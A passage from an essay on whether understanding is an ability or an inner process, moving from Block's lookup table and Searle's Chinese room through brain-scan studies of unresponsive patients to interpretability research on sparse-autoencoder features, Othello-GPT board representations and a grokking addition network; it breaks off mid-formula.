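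Block's argument leaves open what understanding is. He imagines Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our journals, but whose minds work very differently from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent, so he rules out one kind of processing without requiring any particular kind. He says his machine's processing lacks the necessary "richness", but admits he can't say much about what this is. He compares himself to someone who knows a definition of life is wrong because it implies that paper clips are alive, even without having a better definition.

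The argument also doesn't let us conclude that a system understands just because it isn't a lookup table. Weizenbaum's program ELIZA understood nothing, even though it had no table of whole conversations.

Block doubts that the disqualifying mechanisms have anything interesting in common, so we may not be able to list them all and check for each one. He imagines a computer that has no stored conversations and works out what you would say by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks it only mimics your thinking, though he calls this arguable and doesn't fully defend it.

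Block uses this example partly against Dennett's proposal to amend the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without a search that grows exponentially with the task. This amendment would exclude the table, but perhaps not the particle computer, which could go on solving the same equations for years. Block also points out that the amendment places a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who accepts it has already accepted psychologism.

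### Replies for the ability view

People who hold that understanding is an ability have several possible responses. One is that Block's machine lacks the ability because it can't cope with anything new. *A Loosely Wittgensteinian Conception of the Linguistic Understanding of Artificial Neural Networks* treats flexibility with new inputs and tasks, which requires learning, as the mark of intelligence, and contrasts understanding something with having learned it by heart. This seems to disqualify the machine.

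But the failure would be hard to detect within the hour. Suppose someone tells the machine that a "blonk" is a wet Tuesday, then asks whether it has ever got married on a blonk. It will reply sensibly, because the programmers prepared for that conversation along with all the others. The failure shows only after the hour, when the machine has no prepared replies left, or in a second conversation, when it has no record of the new word.

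Block says that people have limits too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for five hundred years. The obvious answer is that a person could have continued if she had lived, while the machine has no replies left. Block thinks this answer relies on a theory of her mental mechanisms, because it separates her grasp of language from her memory, her boredom and her mortality. That is a problem for a strict behaviourist, but less of one for the ability view, because we often distinguish between lacking an ability and being unable to use it. We don't need a theory of a swimmer's muscles to say that she still knows how to swim when she has cramp.

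Someone who holds the ability view might also say that the competence belongs to the machine's makers. Block agrees, but he denies that this would make every designed machine stupid. If engineers built in general methods of learning and solving problems, the intelligence would be the machine's own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even if her parents did a great deal to produce it.

The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami takes this line further in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), arguing that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not because of its inner processes. He compares the machine to a man who courts a woman with poetry that someone else whispers to him. On his view, it is wrong to say that the machine answers questions, since it only recites other people's answers. Ben-Yami concludes, with Wittgenstein, that as far as psychology is concerned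 there may be chaos inside.

This is probably the most natural reply, and it fits Bennett and Hacker's insistence that we judge behaviour in its circumstances. But it makes the verdict depend on the machine's history. Block imagines a cosmic accident producing exactly the same machine, and says it would be just as unintelligent even though nobody wrote its replies. Ben-Yami's supporters could answer that its output wouldn't be language, just as pebbles that the tide happened to arrange into "HELP" wouldn't be a cry for help. Even so, they can't ignore mechanisms altogether, because if we don't know a system's history, we may have to look inside it to find out whether it is reciting.

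McDermott rejects the intuition that the machine is unintelligent. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind well enough to talk like Aunt Bertha. Programmers often speed up a program by computing results in advance and storing them, and they have automatic rules for this. Taking this far enough would turn the Aunt Bertha program into a table. McDermott thinks that if we credit the original program with mental states, we should credit the table with them, since it is the same program with a shorter lifespan. He thinks people are misled because they compare a person with the trivial lookup routine instead of the whole table.

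The rules guarantee only that the new program gives the same replies as the old one, and Block denies that this is enough. A woman who once worked out that 17 × 23 is 391 and wrote it down isn't multiplying when she later reads the answer. McDermott could point out that people also store results. A child who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 hasn't stopped understanding multiplication, but she could still work it out, and the table can't work anything out. However, McDermott claims only that we can't dismiss out of hand the possibility that the table is intelligent, and an intuition about something so far beyond our experience may be too weak to refute that claim.

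### The Chinese room

Block objects to a particular way of producing answers, and allows that some symbol-manipulating machines could be intelligent. Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that no program is enough for understanding. One of his examples is the work of Roger Schank, whose programs at Yale answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't include that detail.

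Searle, who can't read Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with Chinese texts and English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to others, based only on their shapes. He doesn't know it, but the symbols that come in are stories and questions, and the ones he hands out are answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. A computer running the same rules as a program has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

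The ability view also implies that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but for a different reason. He lacks many of the abilities that normally go with understanding it. If someone asks him in English what the story was about, he can't say. If a note in Chinese warns him that the building is on fire, he will hand out a suitable reply and stay where he is.

According to the systems reply, the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system understands Chinese. Bennett and Hacker's point about parts and wholes gives this reply some support. They say that a person understands English although no part of her brain does, so we can't infer that a whole doesn't understand just because one of its parts doesn't.

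Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Supporters of the reply may say that his head now contains two systems, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle says the English system knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which. His opponents deny that the Chinese system's knowledge is so limited.

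In an exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett quotes a letter in which Searle insists that bits of paper add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replies that nobody said they did, because the claim is about the whole system. He is right, and the man's ignorance doesn't show that the system understands nothing. But his reply gives no reason to think the system does understand, apart from its good answers, and Searle's example was meant to show that good answers aren't enough.

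The brain-simulator reply is meant to give a better reason for thinking that a program understands. In this version, the program simulates every nerve signal in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads a story and answers questions about it. Searle responds by imagining a man who opens and closes valves in a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, until the Chinese answer comes out. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he finds it absurd to suppose that the two together do. He argues that the pipes reproduce the pattern of the signals but not the brain's power to cause mental states, just as a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet.

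A simulation of rain doesn't get anything wet, but a simulation of an adding machine produces real sums. The dispute is over whether understanding is more like rain or like addition, and the water-pipe example doesn't settle it.

### Searle's causal powers

Searle and Wittgenstein would agree that finding the right program inside something doesn't settle whether it understands, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wittgenstein thinks it is a mistake to look for understanding among inner processes. Searle thinks understanding is a biological product of the brain, and that people who study programs are studying the wrong feature of the brain. In a later article quoted in MIT course notes, Searle separates the question of whether a program by itself constitutes thinking from questions about what physical systems can cause.

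Searle accepts that machines can think, since he says we are such machines ourselves. He thinks an artificial machine could understand Chinese if it had causal powers equal to the relevant powers of the brain. He says it is an empirical question whether Martians made of different stuff have these powers, like whether photosynthesis could take place without chlorophyll. So in his view, if we knew that a machine had those causal powers, we would know that it understood.

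A biologist can find out whether a strange plant photosynthesises by checking whether it uses light to make sugar, even without knowing whether it contains chlorophyll. Searle has no similar way to check whether the Martians understand. He can't rely on their good conversation, because the Chinese room produces that too.

He does say that people who study the mind must assume that human beings have mental states, just as physicists assume that physical objects exist. This gives scientists clear cases to start from, since they can study the brains of people who understand Chinese. But those brains have both a certain chemistry and a certain pattern of signals, and the human cases alone don't show which of these a Martian would need. To decide that, scientists need some view of what understanding is, which is the point of the conceptual-versus-causal objection.

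Like Block, Searle uses facts about mechanisms to defeat claims that something has a mind. He admits that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to suppose that it had a mind, until we had some reason not to. For him, learning that a program produced the behaviour would be such a reason. He says we attribute minds to animals partly because of how they behave and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. The case is stronger still for a person who can't speak or move, because we can compare her brain with those of people who can tell us what they understood.

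## Can brain activity show that an unresponsive patient understands?

In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and colleagues published a case of this kind in *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*. The patient was a 23-year-old woman who had suffered a severe brain injury in a road accident five months earlier. Doctors had diagnosed a persistent vegetative state, meaning she was awake for part of the day but did nothing they could recognise as voluntary.

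Owen's team put the patient in a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen as a rough guide to which parts of the brain are active. They told her to imagine either playing tennis or walking through the rooms of her home, for 30 seconds at a time, with rests in between. Twelve healthy volunteers followed the same instructions. When they imagined tennis, activity rose in the supplementary motor area, which is involved in planning movements, and when they imagined their homes, it rose in other regions, including one that responds to places. The patient's scans showed the same two patterns, each after the matching instruction.

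The team said this "confirmed beyond any doubt that she was consciously aware". Greenberg (2007), in *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, thought this claim extraordinary and suggested that her brain might have reacted unconsciously to the last word of each command. Nachev and Husain (2007), in another *Comment on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"*, pointed out that things people associate with an action can activate the brain areas for that action, even when people aren't aware of those things. They would have liked a comparison between "imagine playing tennis" and "do not imagine playing tennis", since the two commands share nearly all their words. But the second command is hard to obey, because trying not to imagine something tends to bring it to mind.

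Owen's team replied that automatic reactions to words usually fade within a few seconds, whereas the patient's brain activity lasted half a minute, until she was due to rest. In healthy people, sentences that merely mentioned tennis did not produce lasting activity. Nachev and Husain had already objected that the blood signal is slow, but a lag of several seconds would hardly explain activity that lasted this long. A reflex to a single word therefore seems unlikely, though an injured brain might react differently from a healthy one.

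According to The Psychologist, the neuroscientist Lionel Naccache asked why the patient couldn't act deliberately if she was conscious, since the motor pathways in her brain were undamaged. But *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) notes that a fault at any step between hearing a command and moving can stop a patient from obeying it. The study looks for voluntary facial movements too slight for doctors to notice.

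### Nachev and Hacker's objection

Parashkev Nachev then wrote a longer critique with Peter Hacker, *Covert cognition in the persistent vegetative state* (2010). They argue that the experiment did not show that the patient was engaged in any mental activity. The volunteers' scans show that people who imagine tennis have a certain pattern of brain activity. It does not follow that anyone with the pattern is imagining tennis, just as the fact that gold glitters doesn't mean that everything that glitters is gold.

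There is evidence that a pattern of brain activity can occur without the thought it is taken to indicate. The supplementary motor area is also active when people watch someone else act, or when they hold back from acting themselves. Some patients with parietal lobe damage fail to see an object on one side when another appears on the other side at the same time, yet their visual areas respond strongly to the object they missed. If these patients had been unable to speak, someone who reasoned as Owen did would have concluded that they saw it.

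Nachev and Hacker also reject the argument that understanding is the best explanation of the scans. We can infer from wet grass that it has rained, without first ruling out other causes, because we know how grass usually gets wet. But we don't know how often a badly injured brain produces these patterns without any thought. They say that scans of healthy volunteers can't settle this, because the difference between the volunteers and the patient is what is in question.

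More generally, they apply Bennett and Hacker's argument about correlations to these patients. Researchers have to check a brain test against what people say and do, which isn't possible with a patient who doesn't respond.

The complaint about logic is fair against anyone who claims to be beyond doubt. But most diagnoses have the same form. Measles causes a rash, this child has the rash, so she probably has measles. What matters is how often the rash appears without measles, and the same is true of the scan:

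odds after the scan = odds before it × P(pattern if she is following the command) / P(pattern if she is not)

Nachev and Hacker accept that correlations can support such inferences. Their strongest objection is that nobody knew the denominator for patients like this one.

They go too far in saying that nothing could serve as a check. They themselves say that a psychological attribute needs some link to the outside world, but that the two need not occur at the same time. Some unresponsive patients recover. If those who had positive scans could often say afterwards which game they had been asked to imagine, and those without positive scans couldn't, the test would have passed a check against ordinary criteria. Sleep researchers similarly rely on what people report after waking. Many patients would have forgotten, though, and those who recover may not be typical.

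Owen's team had also inferred that the patient decided to cooperate. Nachev and Hacker reply that if her brain had shown no response, the researchers would have concluded that she couldn't do the task, not that she had refused. To show that she was choosing, the team would have needed to let her do different things on different occasions.

### Answers from inside the scanner

A second experiment came close to this. In *Willful Modulation of Brain Activity in Disorders of Consciousness*, Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues (2010) gave the two imagery tasks to 54 patients. *Consensus on covert awareness*, a 2025 study of expert opinion, reports that five succeeded. Two of them had a diagnosis of vegetative state, and three were minimally conscious, meaning they showed occasional but reproducible signs of awareness.

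The researchers asked one of the five patients six yes-or-no questions about his life, such as whether his father's name was Alexander. They asked him to imagine playing tennis for one answer and being in his home for the other. His scans indicated the correct answer to five of the questions but showed too little activity to interpret on the sixth. Nobody had managed to communicate with him at the bedside.

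These answers are much harder to explain away than the 2006 scans. Nachev and Hacker imagine a patient who can only keep repeating whatever activity she was last told to do. They think this condition would fully explain the 2006 scans. It would not explain the answers, because the questions didn't mention tennis or houses, and the signal to respond was the same word every time. Something in the man had to connect the question with what he knew about his father, and the answer with the code.

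The sticky-keyed patient might still understand something. Nachev and Hacker say elsewhere in the same article that imagining tennis requires having the concept of tennis and recalling what the game involves. If she imagines tennis whenever she is told to, she has understood at least that much. They could reply that only her brain activity repeats and that she imagines nothing, but then they would need a reason to think that injured brains do this.

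Nachev and Hacker agree that a patient could show understanding through brain activity if he used it as a code. In their view the means of communication matters little, since someone can speak with an electronic voice or gesture with an artificial hand. They just want the patient to communicate more with the code. A brain that produced one of the two patterns at random would have a 1 in 32 chance, or (½)⁵, of getting five answers in a row right. Spelling would be far more convincing, because there are 26¹⁰, or about 141 trillion, strings of ten letters, and hardly any of them are English words.

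Nachev and Hacker also want researchers to credit the patient only with the abilities he displays. They propose running Turing's test in reverse, to see whether a patient's messages are too rich for a simple program to have produced. A simple program could answer six questions about someone's past, but it could not have written the book that the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby, who was almost completely paralysed, dictated by blinking. Nachev and Hacker say they would have been just as sure of his mind if he had dictated it through a scanner.

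Correct answers could come without understanding if a programmer had stored them, as in Block's table. Nobody had done that to this patient, who presumably learned his father's name as other children do. So it is reasonable to explain his answers by saying that he understood the questions, although that explanation would be naive for an unknown machine. But Nachev and Hacker are right that his answers show nothing about harder questions. A man who can confirm his father's name may not be able to weigh up whether he wants his treatment to continue. They recommend describing what each patient can and cannot do instead of labelling him conscious or unconscious, which would also be more useful to his doctors.

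### Testing hundreds of patients

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, collected results from 353 adults at six centres. Researchers use the term "cognitive motor dissociation" for the condition of patients who do not visibly respond to commands but show a response in their brain activity. The adults were tested with fMRI, electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, or, in about a third of cases, both. Of the 241 patients with no visible response to commands, 60 (25 per cent) responded on at least one of the brain tests. Among the 140 in a coma or vegetative state, 28 (20 per cent) did.

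The brain tests detected a response in only 43 (38 per cent) of the 112 patients who could visibly follow commands. Bodien and colleagues suggest that keeping up a mental task for several minutes is harder than obeying a single command at the bedside. A negative result is therefore poor evidence that a patient doesn't understand, and it can't outweigh the evidence that she does if she squeezes a hand when asked.

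Bodien and colleagues also found that the share of patients who responded covertly ranged from 2 per cent at one centre to 45 per cent at another, perhaps because the centres used different methods and recruited different patients. In patients who had both tests, fMRI and EEG agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. The team says that patients' awareness may fluctuate between tests, or that the two methods may measure different things.

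*Towards the use of functional near-infrared spectroscopy as an assessment tool*, a 2026 review, covers another way to do the test, which measures blood oxygen by shining light through the skull. In the largest study of command-following it describes, 7 of 50 patients without behavioural signs of awareness showed covert awareness, and these seven were more likely to have a good outcome. Recovery isn't a direct check on understanding, because a healthier brain might both produce better scans and recover sooner, whether or not the patient followed the instructions.

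Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues (2026), in *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, found a way to measure part of the bottom figure in the odds. They rebuilt published EEG methods and ran them on recordings of patients who had received no commands. A patient can't obey a command that nobody gave, so the researchers knew that every positive result was false without relying on the patient's behaviour. This partly answers Nachev and Hacker's claim that the error rates must remain unknown.

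Seven of the ten command-following methods gave false positives for at most 6.9 per cent of the patients in the first set, but the other three did so for 14 to 23 per cent. The worst was a 2011 method that Bodien and colleagues list among those their centres had tested on healthy people. It treated overlapping measurements from a single command as independent. When Gorenshtein and colleagues corrected this, the false positives among new patients fell from 22.9 to 0.8 per cent. The corrected method still detected a response in 93 per cent of sessions in which stroke patients alternated between imagining movements and resting, but it could seldom tell whether they were imagining moving their left hand or their right. So it may detect that a patient is doing something when asked, but not whether it is the task she was given.

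It would be wrong to read these error rates straight into Bodien and colleagues' results, since the centres used several methods and often checked recordings by hand. But a rough calculation shows how much the rates matter. Let p be the share of unresponsive patients who really follow commands, and f the share of the others who test positive anyway. If the tests detect covert followers as often as they detect visible ones, then

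0.25 = 0.38p + f(1 − p).

If the false-positive rate, f, is 5 per cent, then the share of patients who covertly follow commands, p, is about 61 per cent, and roughly nine in ten positive results are genuine. If f is 20 per cent, p is about 28 per cent, and only about four in ten positive results are genuine. The assumption about covert followers is the hardest to check, because nobody has independently identified them. Recordings made without commands also miss any automatic reaction to the words of an instruction, because the patient doesn't hear one.

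If a test misses a patient's response, doctors may withdraw treatment from someone who can hear them discussing it. Nachev and Hacker point out that if a test detects a response that isn't there, it may give the family groundless hope, or make relatives who agreed to end treatment feel needlessly guilty.

### Why the inference persuades

The man who answered questions and the woman in the 2006 study had both understood speech before their injuries, so researchers only had to show that this ability might have survived. If the same two patterns appeared in a Finn who had never learned English, we would suspect a fault in the equipment. Nachev and Hacker warn that injury may have changed how the brain works, which is a good reason to want more evidence. But they also say that damage to one ability often spares another. Some people lose their speech and still understand what others tell them.

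The researchers also knew what the patterns meant because they had worked with volunteers who could talk. These volunteers understood the instructions by any ordinary standard and could say afterwards whether they had followed them. Bennett and Hacker's argument about conceptual priority would lead us to expect this reliance on speakers, but researchers can still use what they learned from the volunteers to interpret the scans of a patient who can't speak.

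The scan can also show that a patient is following a command, as a movement would. Owen's team found that the patient's brain responded to speech almost normally, but did not regard this as proof of awareness, because brains can process some speech during sleep or anaesthesia. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* likewise distinguishes patients who follow commands covertly from those whose brains only process language. Imagining tennis is better evidence than activity in the language areas, even though that activity is presumably closer to the mechanism of understanding. The patient imagines tennis when asked, and another patient could use it to say yes.

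So these experiments verify that a patient understands without explaining how. They didn't show how the man worked out what the questions meant, and a doctor who found that he could twitch a toe at will could have used that to ask him the same questions. Internal evidence can replace behaviour, but it is convincing in large part because it is used like behaviour. Nachev and Hacker fear that if brain activity can replace what people say and do, it will soon be allowed to overrule it. These cases don't require that, because the man hadn't denied understanding the questions and his injury could explain his silence.

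A language model meets few of these conditions. It doesn't belong to a kind whose members we already agree can understand, and it has no past in which it clearly understood. Nobody has matched patterns in its activations with understanding in similar systems that everyone agrees understand. It can also answer in words, so it doesn't need a signal to replace its answers. People who doubt that its words express understanding would have the same doubt about an internal signal that only repeated them, so evidence from inside the model would have to add something its answers leave out.

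## What have researchers found inside neural networks that resembles understanding?

Researchers have found structures inside neural networks that nobody could infer from the networks' answers, and philosophers often discuss three of them in debates about understanding. The first, found in a chatbot, is a feature that tracks the Golden Gate Bridge. The second is a record of the board in a network trained only on lists of Othello moves. The third is the circle that the small adding network uses. The original experiments date from 2022 to 2024, and later researchers have confirmed some of their conclusions and corrected others. Beckmann and Queloz treat such findings as signs of different grades of understanding, but one can describe each of them without using that word.

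### The bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) searched for features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic, and published the results in *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

Searching one unit at a time doesn't work well, because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) notes that nerve cells do this too. Many researchers explain this behavior in neural networks by superposition, the idea that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions. A space with 512 dimensions can hold only 512 directions that are all at right angles to each other, but it can hold far more that are nearly at right angles. If only a few properties matter at any moment, directions that overlap slightly will seldom interfere with each other.

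A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to pull these directions apart. It takes a list of activations x and computes a strength for each of its features:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

It then rebuilds x as well as it can by adding up the features' directions dᵢ, each in proportion to its strength:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Training adjusts the weights to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

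|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) |dᵢ|

The first term measures the error in the reconstructed activations. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder does best when it reconstructs the activations from a few features and leaves the rest at zero. Researchers don't specify in advance what the features should represent. They name each feature after training by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

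Templeton's team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any token (a word or piece of a word), and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the originals. About 65 per cent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

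One of these responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. To check this, the team had a larger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade how well the text matched that description in about a thousand places where the feature was active. The match was nearly always good where the feature was strongly active. The team also gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. This feature was on average more active than any other in every case they show. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text. So the feature can't just be a detector for the words "Golden Gate".

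The team then fixed the feature at ten times its highest recorded value while the model was answering questions. Normally, when asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was an artificial intelligence and didn't have one. With the feature turned up, according to Beckmann and Queloz, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its towers and cables. Anthropic briefly let the public chat with a version altered this way, which it announced in *Golden Gate Claude*.

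This result shows that the feature can affect what the model writes, but not how much it usually contributes, because the model never reaches ten times the maximum by itself.

Templeton and colleagues also found a feature that became active at the typo "rihgt" (for "right") in programs written in Python, C or Scheme. It was not active when the same typo appeared in an English sentence, but it did respond to other bugs, such as dividing by zero. When the researchers increased the feature's activation on a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, the model predicted the output the program would have given without the bug.

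Another feature became active on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that add only by calling another function. The researchers showed the model a function that multiplies its two inputs and asked for the result for 1 and 2. The model correctly output 2. When they turned up the addition feature, it output 3, with the explanation that the function returns the sum of its inputs.

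The team also measured what features contribute at their ordinary strength by switching them off one at a time. They gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels", and measured how strongly it favoured "sad" over "happy" each time. The two active features that mattered most were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Because the team hadn't amplified these features, the result is better evidence of what the model normally does than the answers about the bridge are.

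### Doubts about the autoencoders

The names that researchers give to features can mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge when the bridge feature is active. Templeton's team had already said that weak activations also occur for similar bridges and other monuments, and that the strongest activations have the most influence on what the model writes. That is a reasonable defence of the name, but weak activity in the feature still doesn't show that the model is processing something about the bridge. The team also found it hard to measure the opposite error, how often a feature is inactive when the thing it supposedly tracks is present.

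The list of features is certainly incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60 per cent of them. What they found also depended on how many features they allowed the autoencoder. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each more specific. It is not obvious which of these, if any, are the units the model itself uses. The team admits that there is no independent standard for a correct list, since accurately reconstructing the model's internal activity from few features is only a proxy for what they want.

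Two studies from 2025 make this problem worse. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. On one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B, the autoencoders shared only about 30 per cent of their features. Heap and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, applied the method to networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Automatic graders rated many of the resulting features about as easy to interpret as those from trained networks, presumably because some of the structure in ordinary text survives even a random calculation.

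Sharkey and colleagues, who include several of the method's developers, say current ways of decomposing networks lack solid theoretical foundations. I think this casts more doubt on the claim that a model is built out of such features than on the bridge feature itself. A random network might well contain a direction that correlates with the bridge, but amplifying that direction would not make the network write sensible sentences about being the bridge.

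### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, anyone can work out from the moves which squares hold which discs, so researchers have an agreed list of what there is to find, which they lack for a language model. The game is played on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the middle. Black and White take turns to place a disc, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

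In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a small network of the same type as a language model, to continue lists of Othello moves. The lists used 60 arbitrary symbols, one for each square that players can fill. The researchers gave the network no explicit information that there was a board, that some squares were next to each other, or that discs could change colour. The 20 million training games consisted of random legal moves, so predicting them didn't require learning how to win.

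On games outside its training data, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A second copy, trained on about 140,000 games between human players, did worse, at 5.17 per cent, probably because it had seen far fewer games.

Li's team tested whether the network had memorised the games, like a small version of Block's table. Black has four possible opening moves. The team removed every game that began with one of them, C5, and trained a new network on 20 million games from the other three quarters of the game tree. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent on sequences it had never seen, so it wasn't looking up whole games. It could still have been using some simpler regularity in the order of the moves, and the researchers point out that different orders can lead to the same position.

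They therefore looked for the board inside the network by training probes to read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong about at least 20 per cent of the squares, not much better than on a network with random weights. Non-linear probes, which have an extra layer of their own, had an error rate of only 1.7 per cent in the seventh of the network's eight layers.

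A probe with an extra layer can do some calculating itself, so it might work out the board from the moves instead of finding it in the network. To test for this, the researchers applied the same kind of probe to a network with random weights, which also preserves some information about the moves. The probe was wrong about 26 per cent of the time on that network, so the trained network must have done most of the calculating needed to get from the moves to the board.

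To find out whether the network used this information, the team changed it. They took a position from a game, chose a square, and gradually adjusted the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different colour. Then they let the network finish its calculation. If the altered board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the network's eight highest-ranked moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal moves were missing.

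In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the network's predictions averaged 0.12 errors on the altered board, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, so the network could not have memorized what to do in them. The errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li's team concluded that the network's record of the board was not linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Li's team had probed for the wrong property. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white, so the record for an untouched disc switches with every move.

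Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were right about up to 99.6 per cent of squares. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were right about roughly 75 per cent in the same network. A little algebra shows why the choice of words matters so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be 1 if it is Black's turn and −1 if it is White's. If we write black as 1 and white as −1, then

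colour = m × t.

A linear probe can only compute something like pm + qt + r, where p, q and r are fixed numbers, and no choice of these numbers gives the right sign for all four combinations of m and t. A linear probe therefore can't work out the colour, even though the colour is easy to work out from what the network records.

The discovery also made the interventions simpler. Instead of adjusting the activations many times with the help of a probe, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg added a single direction to them in each layer:

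x′ = x + αv

Here v is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty", and α sets how far to push. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the network made an average of 0.10 errors by the rules of the altered board. When they erased a disc, the average was 0.02. Without any intervention, it was about 2.7 in both cases.

They also found that some attention heads attend only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's, which fits the idea that the network sorts discs by owner. Another direction tracks which discs the last move flipped.

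The researchers warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. The rules treat the two players alike, so "mine" and "yours" suit the task better than "black" and "white", which seem the obvious words to someone looking at a board. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks some information, because the researchers may just have looked for it in the wrong terms.

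The network's record of the board corresponds to a board it was never shown, and the network uses that record to choose legal moves, even though none of this required it to know what a disc or a game is. The record is less reliable late in the game, and it doesn't represent anything outside the list of moves, at least not in any way the network could check.

### Later Othello experiments

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven larger and more varied models on the game, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, each predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates ranged from 2.8 to 6.2 per cent. Some had already been trained on ordinary language, which often made them slower to learn the game.

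Yuan and Søgaard also fed two models the same moves, learned a linear mapping from one model's activations to the other's, and measured how closely the activations agreed after mapping. The similarity ranged from about 69 to 97 per cent (their abstract mentions up to 99). They regard this as considerably stronger evidence that the models learn the layout of the board than the earlier experiments provided.

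That seems too generous to me. Yuan and Søgaard compared the models with each other, not with the board, and two models that relied on the same shallow regularities would also look alike. The models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games, and in their results, models trained on that many random games still predicted illegal moves 24 to 38 per cent of the time. The study is good evidence that many kinds of network can learn to make legal moves and that their activations become similar as they do. The evidence that such a network tracks the board still comes mainly from the probes and interventions on Othello-GPT, though Yuan and Søgaard cite related studies of chess, draughts and mazes.

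### How the adding network learned

Nanda, Chan and colleagues could describe their adding network more completely than anyone has described Othello-GPT, because it had only one layer of attention and performed only one task. In roughly its first 1,400 passes through the training sums, the network memorised their answers but did very badly on other sums. Its answers to new sums hardly improved for thousands of passes after that. Then they improved quickly, and by about 14,000 passes nearly all of them were right. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

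The change was more gradual inside the network than in its answers. The researchers stopped the training at many points and tested two altered versions of the network, one with only the part of the calculation that relies on circles and one without that part. The version with only that part improved steadily between about the 1,400th and the 9,400th pass, long before the intact network could answer new sums. By the end of that period, the intact network had a working method, but it also had memorised answers that interfered with it. A penalty on large weights during training gradually eliminated the memorised answers, and the network answered new sums correctly only after they were gone.

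The researchers divide the network's training into three phases, but they don't claim that there was a first sum it added. So looking inside the network did not reveal a single moment like the one Wittgenstein's objector expected to find in the pupil's brain.

### 55 + 71 by rotation

The network places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, where the frequency k is the whole number of times we go round the circle while counting from 0 to 113. If k is 1, each step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2 degrees. These angles add up to 401.4 degrees, which is a full turn plus 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. This is the right answer because 55 + 71 = 126 = 113 + 13, and going past a full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113.

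The network doesn't store angles as such, only their cosines and sines. To add two angles α and β, it relies on a formula from school trigonometry:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

For 55 and 71 this gives (−0.997)(−0.692) − (0.083)(−0.722) = 0.750, which is the cosine of 41.4 degrees. A similar formula gives the sine. The middle of the network approximates these multiplications.

At the end, the network gives every possible answer c a score, and the answer with the highest score wins. For a single frequency, the score of c for the sum a + b is

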